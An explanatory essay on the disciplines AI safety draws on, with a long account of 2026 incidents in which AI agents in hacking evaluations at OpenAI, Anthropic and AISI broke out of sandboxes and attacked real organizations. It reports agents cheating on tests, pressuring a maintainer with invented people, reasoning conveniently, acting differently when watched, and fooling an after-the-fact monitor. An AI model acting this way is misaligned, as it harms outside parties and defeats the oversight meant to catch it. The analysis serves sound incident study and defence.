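# The academic disciplines and security skills that AI safety needs

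## Why no single discipline covers AI safety

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The harm can come from an accident, from a person misusing a system, or from the system's own behavior. Nearly all of these systems are built with machine learning. Their developers fitted a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand, so even they cannot tell how it will behave just by inspecting it. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are called AI labs.

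Much of the technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Alignment and safety overlap but are not the same. A model that does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants to commit fraud, while a misaligned model may harm nobody if it has no access to anything.

### What belongs to the field

People who work on AI safety disagree about what the field includes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expect many researchers to agree with this definition, which they call the Safety Conception, when asked, but they think people in the field often act as if it were false.

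They argue that it does so by sliding into one of two narrower ideas of AI safety. The first restricts AI safety to catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to systems more capable than today's. The second treats it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce the risk. Against the first idea, they point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and that harms of different severity can share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Against the second, they list work that clearly belongs to the field but uses no engineering method, such as asking whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, or proposing to license models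 according to the amount of computation used to train them. The published literature seems to support the first objection. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a review of AI safety papers in which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete mitigation.

Their practical argument is weaker. They compare a research community that ranks projects by expected reduction in harm with one that considers only catastrophes and one that considers only engineering, and conclude that the first would prevent the most harm. This is close to true by construction, because a community that could rank every project by the harm it would prevent would beat one that had ruled some projects out beforehand. Real funders cannot rank projects with any precision, and a narrower definition may keep them from spreading their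 money over everything.

In the older usage of safety science, which grew up around industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the word, when applied to AI, spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to less severe ones, such as milder effects on mental wellbeing. The paper takes no side on whether this is progress overall. The broader meaning draws attention to neglected harms, but it can also dilute the word until severe cases get too little attention. Keeping "serious" in the definition is a partial remedy, though someone still has to decide which harms are serious.

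These worries undermine part of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account, but it can still define AI safety by the aim of the work, whatever its method. If so, AI safety doesn't belong to any one discipline by default, and the disciplines it needs depend on where the harm comes from.

### Four questions about any harm

Harm from a deployed AI system depends on what the model tends to do, what it can access, what people do with it, and which rules its makers must follow. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, and they require different kinds of evidence.

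Researchers run experiments to learn what a model tends to do. They test it on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), change the training, and test it again. The result is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests the model complied with.

The model's reach depends on the system around it, including the accounts it logs in with, its network connections and the tools it can call. Security engineering is the work of designing and running such systems to withstand attack. Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. They then attack the whole system themselves, with the owner's permission, which is called red-teaming. Much of the rest of their work is operational security, the daily configuring, checking and monitoring that keeps protections working as designed. Unlike a benchmark,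 which samples inputs, an attacker searches for one that works and then reuses it. Adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on models and defences against them, also takes the attacker's viewpoint but usually focuses more on the model than on the system around it.

Learning what people do with an AI system requires studying people, through interviews, surveys, observation or controlled experiments. Such studies can measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with other tools. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) describes explainable AI as a case where guesses about human behaviour were wrong. The field built methods for making models show their reasons, assuming that people would then make better decisions with them. Later experiments with users found that explanations can make people rely on the model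 too much and decide worse.

The rules include statutes, contracts and liability, as well as the incentives inside a company, which may conflict with the legal rules. The evidence comes from legal texts, internal records and the history of organizations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites Boeing, which added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner under business pressure and told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was enough evidence. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

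Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is sociotechnical, meaning that it depends on people and institutions as well as on technology, and that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Their clearest AI example is a model that American healthcare providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss risks from hypothetical future systems as a distraction, which their argument does not require. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that traditional safety engineering has no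 analogue for harm from autonomous AI agents. If that is right, AI safety also needs more than the lessons of past disasters.

### A chat agent that gives away an address

An invented case shows how the four questions differ. A broadband company puts a customer-service agent on its website. The agent runs on a model licensed from an AI lab and can look up any customer's record. A man who has separated from his wife opens a chat, says he is arranging a delivery for her, and asks the agent to confirm the address on her account. She moved out three months ago and has not told him where she lives. The agent gives him the address.

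A machine-learning researcher would treat this as a tendency of the model. She would write several hundred variants of the request, count how often the agent disclosed something it shouldn't, and train the model until the rate fell from, say, eight in a hundred to one in a hundred. That may be enough against a careless caller, but it isn't enough against the husband, who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 chats is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. She is likely to overlook that the agent didn't need to read the wife's record at all.

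A security engineer would start by moving the identity check out of the model and into ordinary code, so that the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's record. An anonymous caller then can't talk the address out of the model, because the model never receives it. The engineer would also consider insider threat, which is harm done by a person or program that already has authorized access, as the agent does. Another test would be prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an old complaint on the account. But the engineer may overlook that the couple shared a password for nine years. The husband can log in as his wife and read the address off the screen, even though every control works as designed.

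Someone who studies users would have a fair chance of discovering shared passwords by interviewing forty households. She might also discover that the call-centre staff who are supposed to approve the agent's unusual requests stopped reading them after the first week. But her forty households probably include nobody who is trying to find a former partner, and she would learn little from interviews about how the model responds to wordings that no customer has tried yet.

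A lawyer would ask which of the two companies must answer for the disclosure, whether the broadband company had good grounds for giving the agent access to addresses, and whether it now has to warn the wife, which is probably the most urgent matter for her. He can also change the company's incentives. If a leak costs the company nothing, it may delay the engineer's fix for a long time while it works on the new billing system. But he cannot tell from a contract whether the fix works.

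In this case the easiest fix came from security engineering, but that depended on the details. If the agent had been answering a medical helpline, where it must read sensitive records and decide what to tell a worried relative, no permission setting would have solved the problem, and the model's own judgement would have mattered much more.

### A field that began inside machine learning

Early definitions of AI safety covered mainly the first of the four questions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which shaped the field's technical agenda, concerned unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design, in the wording quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini. Later definitions kept the technical framing. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, defined its subject as machine-learning research with an emphasis on long-term and rare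 but extreme risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University also called AI safety an area of machine-learning research.

Treating some safety problems as training problems was reasonable. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding the results of its actions on set tasks, and the model sometimes learns to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it's natural to look for a fix in the training. But a focus on unintended behavior leaves out deliberate harm, such as theft and fraud.

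In 2019 several people inside the field asked for outside help. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of thirty questions that he thought would probably need expertise from elsewhere. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities.) He asked whether economists' work on principals and agents could restate the fear that AI systems will accumulate influence, which techniques for studying animal brains might help researchers understand AI models, and what the field could learn from aerospace engineering, which has strict testing standards. Another question concerned secure containment, which usually relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where a model can act without reaching outside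 systems. Ngo considered the questions about understanding safety problems, rather than solving them, particularly vital. Only one of the thirty questions mentions law, and it asks about legal barriers to automation rather than the legal duties an AI developer should have.

Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued for information security work the same year. Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and other well-resourced attackers to try to steal AI technology from the leading projects. A successful theft could give reckless people a powerful system. It could also speed up a race between projects, leaving less time for safety work. They wanted people who could write threat models, choose defences and keep them running. They also suggested that security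 professionals' habit of looking for ways a design can fail might improve alignment research.

Zabel and Muehlhauser had seen the shortage at Open Philanthropy, which had begun looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and had not found one by the time they wrote. Good candidates could earn six- or seven-figure salaries elsewhere, the job matched no familiar title, and the foundation was wary of telling a newcomer about its grantees' weak points. It also knew too little about the security profession to judge candidates well, which suggests that an organization without expertise in a discipline may struggle to hire for it. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that about 3 to 15 such experts were needed at the time. They thought it more likely than not that more than 25 roles would exist in ten years, and considered more than 75 plausible.

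Calls of this kind have since multiplied. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) says that they almost never name criminology. Any field could publish a similar complaint, and a discipline's own claim to relevance is weak evidence that anyone needs it.

### Machine learning as the core

Even granting all of this, there are good reasons to see machine learning as the core of AI safety and other fields as supplying inputs to it. A model acquires its tendencies in training, and developers can change them at the source there. Permissions and laws constrain a model from outside, and the more it can do and the more freedom its owners give it, the more safety depends on how it behaves when nobody is checking, as with the medical helpline. Machine-learning experiments also give answers in hours, while a field study may take a year and a statute longer. Much of what other disciplines know can also be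 turned into tests. If a lawyer can say which disclosures are wrongful, a machine-learning researcher can turn the answer into a thousand examples and train a model against them. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, describes a similar division of labour, in which researchers on human-AI interaction work out which guarantees people want and machine-learning researchers design systems to provide them.

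*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tests the view fairly directly by asking whether AI agents can do this kind of repair without people. The experiment covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking, prompt injection and privacy violation, and used a small open model that exhibited each one. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, submitted the code to an automated monitor, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and received a score. The rules forbade copying behaviour from a stronger model or training on the test data.

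The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

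In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. In each case the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with a year or more in technical AI safety. The best automated method beat the human ideas on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after a trial and the winning automated method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. A second comparison is more telling, and it found no visible difference between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their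 own direction.

Scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the samples were too small to rule out anything less than a collapse. Anthropic nevertheless wrote in its summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues first posted the paper as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which is more accurate.

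This partly supports the machine-learning-first view, because once a failure has decent tests, improving a model against them looks tractable and increasingly cheap, at about $4 an hour for an agent against $150 for a researcher. But if so, the marginal contribution of human specialists shrinks first for those who devise training methods for known failures. Chen and colleagues leave people to choose or build the benchmarks at the outset, and some of those benchmarks depend on other disciplines. A test for racial stereotypes drew on a 2004 field experiment in which economists studied discrimination in hiring, and the unseen test for privacy consisted of cases under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. An advocate can fairly reply that these are inputs, as the view predicts. But these inputs determine what counts as success, and variety among them matters, since the gains did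 not generalize when the agents trained against a single benchmark. A failure that nobody has noticed yet has no benchmark, and a complaints desk or an incident-response team may well encounter it before a laboratory does.

The experiment also needed some security engineering. Anthropic says it learned that Claude can cheat by extracting test answers from a remote server. Chen and colleagues therefore had the operating system block access to the unseen test data, and afterwards searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating. They confirmed it in 39, mostly cases where agents resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Machine-learning researchers built these protections themselves, so the study shows a need for security skills, but not necessarily for a separate profession.

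The result applies to the broadband company's agent because privacy violation is one of the ten failures. A method like the winning one could lower p, the chance that a single request succeeds. It would not change which records the agent can open, stop the husband from using a password he already knows, or determine who has to warn his wife.

It also doesn't extend to research whose results are hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research consists of tasks with no clear measure of success, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents catch. Developers would then believe they had aligned a system when they hadn't. Chen and colleagues warn that their own results may not carry over to such open-ended work.

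## The unauthorized intrusions during AI security tests in 2026

Before AI labs release a model, they test how well it can hack, so that they know which safeguards it needs. In the usual exercise, called capture the flag, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps) has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The testers switch off the filters that block hacking in the released product to see the most the model can do. In 2026, agents attacked real organizations during tests of this kind at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates the most capable models. Anthropic has since admitted that its testing did not anticipate the failure, so the cases show fairly well which skills people needed to notice and explain it.

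### What happened

The most serious case was probably OpenAI's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July several of its models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. OpenAI's first explanation, reported in BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*, was that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and had worked out that the answers were on Hugging Face.

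People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. According to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*, its teams raised no alarm over misaligned agent activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to the agents, but the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face eventually detected the intrusion itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct how the company learned that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

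OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's systems. An internal research model compromised a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. All six runs took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a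 misunderstanding between the two companies.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a case that the search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems in January. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable and then tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

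AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers one evaluation, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut the tests down within about an hour. The institute found no resulting harm.

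Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. Anthropic's agents used a connection that people had left open by mistake, and AISI's agents used one they had been given.

### One layer of defence

On 30 July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because its models had been wrong about where they were. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a fuller diagnosis, naming a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

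Anthropic's operational failure was to rely largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A security engineer could find this without knowing anything about the model, and it would be true even if the model had behaved perfectly. Security engineers assume that every barrier sometimes fails, so they check what other protection is in place. Suppose that one test setup in 100 has a connection open by mistake, that the agent always uses it, and that a live monitor misses one such action in 20. If the two failures are independent, adding the monitor reduces the share of setups in which the agent does harm from one in 100 to one in 2,000.

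The independence of the defences matters more than their number. People who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to watch it live or to tell the agent which targets are off limits. One false belief can therefore remove several defences at once, and something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic. Its prompts did not say which systems were in scope, and it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

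Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and wrote new rules for the organizations that run them with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment must connect only to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model search the environment for weaknesses beforehand, under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report any way out it finds. During the test, a monitor must watch the model's reasoning, its actions and the network, and end any run that leaves the permitted scope. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity and AI at Georgetown University, had told NPR that OpenAI could have had its agent check the sandbox and used a second AI system to read the agent's outputs.

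Other rules depend on knowing how models behave. Testers must confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible one often look for a way around it. AISI found that faulty prompts in some of its runs had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agent also looked for workarounds in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompts were only part of the cause. The same thing may have happened in October, when a research firm's agents, given a deliberately impossible task, probed the live website of the research organization Epoch AI, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Testers must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the claim is false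 and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

### What the model took its surroundings to be

Anthropic acknowledges that better isolation would have prevented its four intrusions, but it would not have settled whether the models behaved badly. Someone who attacks a real system believing it is a practice target has made a mistake, while someone who suspects it is real and continues is reckless. Network logs look the same in both cases, so researchers have to study the model to tell them apart. They can do this through experiments and through interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally.

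In July, Anthropic relied mostly on what the models had written while working. Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that Claude believed it was one. In September, Anthropic withdrew this conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. It also replaced the term "motivated reasoning" with "biased reasoning".

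The evidence against the July reading came mainly from Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information it had received during its run, without the context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the run prevented it from doing so.

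The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as without them. This seems to me the most damaging result, because it undercuts the excuse that the model would have stopped if it had recognized that the target might be real.

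The model refrained from publishing by that route only when it was told unambiguously that the system was live. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

A further experiment suggests that momentum was a factor. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named targets were in scope, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action. Its answers also depended on who would read them. When asked mid-run whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, compared with 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see.

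Interpretability added only weak evidence. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, and they suggested that Mythos 5 was sometimes less sure than it sounded. But one of these tools can produce false information, and Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more. Those are only useful if the model reports its reasons accurately. The replays avoid this problem, although they use simulated responses and start after the model has already gone wrong.

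The most encouraging finding in the July account, which Anthropic reported with due caution, was that its newest model was the one that stopped when it realized the target was real. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model continued the attack in most cases. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it to.

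The rate of six runs in 141,006 is weak evidence about the models' tendencies, because the total includes runs in which the agent never had an open connection. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

The model's reasoning also matters to security engineers. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the intrusions. The monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

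### Flawed training environments

Anthropic suspects that reinforcement learning is part of the cause. Each training environment has a task and a scoring rule, and reward hacking is likely when the rule has a loophole or the task is impossible to complete honestly.

Anthropic had been dealing with this for some time. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding disclaimer after disclaimer to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In some runs it had also accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its actual reasoning.

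In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Its staff rebuilt the software and the review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the training rewarded cheating. Every environment had to pass a new review before it could return. But human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept those environments in training longer than they should have been, and other flawed environments went undetected.

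To find out what such flaws can lead to, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that a model had cheated in during at least one training run, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. The researchers then tested the trained model in simulations based partly on the AISI and OpenAI incidents, in which another language model simulated the computer systems. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside organizations. It also tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the simulations.

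The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is cleaner, but it cannot separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more reinforcement learning. Comparing with the public models helps a little, because they also went through a lot of reinforcement learning, though they differ in many other ways. The training was also extreme, since Anthropic chose every environment for its flaws. And the public models' good results in simulation fit poorly with the fact that production models attacked real companies.

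Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in its production training became misaligned more generally. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, provides some outside evidence from training that was not part of a lab's production process. The paper reports only some misalignment, and the effect does not seem to appear in every setup.

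The experiment also explains recklessness better than biased reasoning. In one simulation, the trained model attacked an outside system after describing it as real, so the attack did not depend on self-deception. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced the behaviour.

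Newer models appear to do better. In November, Anthropic published Siren, a test that leaves useful but forbidden resources within an agent's reach during routine tasks. Mythos 5 misused them in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series did so in 0.6% to 1.6%, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Anthropic wrote the test after it knew what had gone wrong, so the results are better evidence about this failure than about future ones.

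### The security profession's complaint

Security experts had faulted both companies for poor safeguards before most of this analysis appeared. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported their reactions in Bloomberg within days of Anthropic's first disclosure. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that many in the field would see the lapse as "sloppy". Security firms routinely handle dangerous software in sandboxes and must make sure the sandboxes work. A mainstream firm that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and regulators. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the lapse negligence because neither company had initially detected the break-ins itself.

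Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and OpenAI did not immediately respond, but both companies gave their answers in their own publications. Anthropic had already written that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. In August it added that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents, which took place in a third party's environment. That is a weak defence, since checking suppliers is an ordinary part of security work. Anthropic concedes this in the same post, where it says that its spring security drive, for which it reassigned about 150 product engineers, had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones.

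OpenAI has a better excuse for the escape, because its agents exploited a flaw that the company had not known about, but it has no such excuse for its response. Williams's complaint turned out to be slightly wrong and too lenient, since a tool had raised the alarm in June and people had let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security practitioners, therefore emphasizes monitoring and governance. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause work automatically if nobody resolves it.

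Andrew Morris, whose company GreyNoise Intelligence works with an AI lab on security, told Bloomberg that models "will always lie, cheat and steal" to complete an evaluation. This is false, since investigators found no unsanctioned action in 112 of AISI's 122 runs. It is still a sensible assumption for designing a sandbox, and AISI now recommends something close to it, that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. But the assumption does not help decide whether a model is fit for release, when it will work for millions of people outside any sandbox. For example, assuming the worst would not reveal OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

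### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent decades studying accidents in aerospace and other industries. In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues against explaining an accident as a chain of failures that starts with a broken part or a careless person, because the choice of starting point is partly arbitrary and some accidents involve no broken part. Her examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

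Leveson treats safety as a control problem. An organization sets constraints on what a system may do, and controllers at every level, from software to managers and regulators, have to enforce them. Each controller needs feedback and acts on its own model of the system. Accidents happen when the controls fail to enforce a constraint, often because that model no longer matches the system.

Much of this fits the 2026 cases. The constraint was that test agents must not touch systems outside the exercise. Anthropic and Irregular both had a false picture of the network, which Anthropic passed on to Claude in its prompt, and nobody received feedback that would have corrected it. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Leveson warns about this kind of drift. People at OpenAI did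 receive feedback but did not act on it.

The account fits Mythos 5 less well. In the replays, a truer picture mostly did not change the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that a false picture was not the whole problem. Leveson's scheme allows for this, since a controller can also have a faulty rule for choosing its actions. Nobody can look up that rule in a trained model as an engineer can in an autopilot, so her analysis can locate the fault but needs machine-learning research to explain it. The analysis is more useful for the training process, where Anthropic produced environments faster than reviewers could check them and reviewers overruled correct warnings.

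People can redescribe almost any accident afterwards as a missing control, so a good fit is only modest evidence for the theory. The theory is more useful for the questions it leads an investigator to ask. Leveson would probably start by asking who was supposed to check the connection, and what each company thought the other had done. Anthropic has published long analyses of its model's reasoning, but in its July post it called the original error a "misunderstanding" and did not answer either question.

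### Who investigated

OpenAI divided the investigation by skill. It brought in advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to verify what the agents had done in its own network and in others (OpenAI, 2026). It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess the models' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. They wrote that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's plan of action has a similar division, with separate parts for infrastructure security, monitoring of models' reasoning, alignment and incident response.

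METR thinks such an investigation should cover what the agents did, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. Six days is short for this work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. It requires people who understand reinforcement learning and have access to the company's training records. A firm that specializes in computer break-ins would not normally have that expertise or access.

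METR's expertise also has limits. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) investigated both incidents with security consultants and believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. It has also done a first scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents hacked anyone.

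Anthropic investigated its July cases together with Irregular, then carried out the alignment assessment itself. In September it announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR would have eight weeks, with an optional extension, and wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published the results by late November 2026.

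Two other METR publications from the autumn are easy to confuse with that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November METR published an 11-week study of how AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this study is separate from the hacking investigation. METR has not yet reported on the incidents, so nearly all the evidence about why Claude acted as it did comes from Anthropic, which trained it.

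## Protecting model weights from theft

Security engineers inside an AI lab mostly work on preventing theft, and they guard the model weights most closely. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and needs only enough computers to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The lab can no longer monitor how the thief uses the model or take the copy back. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, adds that a thief can undo the model's safety training.

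Weights are also easier to protect than a lab's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's design, and many of her colleagues need to know it too. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never have to read them directly.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND's team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI labs. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, money and infrastructure behind an operation. They listed 38 ways to get at the weights, from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, placing an agent among the job applicants, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of these methods somewhere. The experts then scored how feasible each attack was for each class, assuming the victim was an average technology company with ordinary protections.

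Each of RAND's five security levels is the protection needed against one class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it must withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
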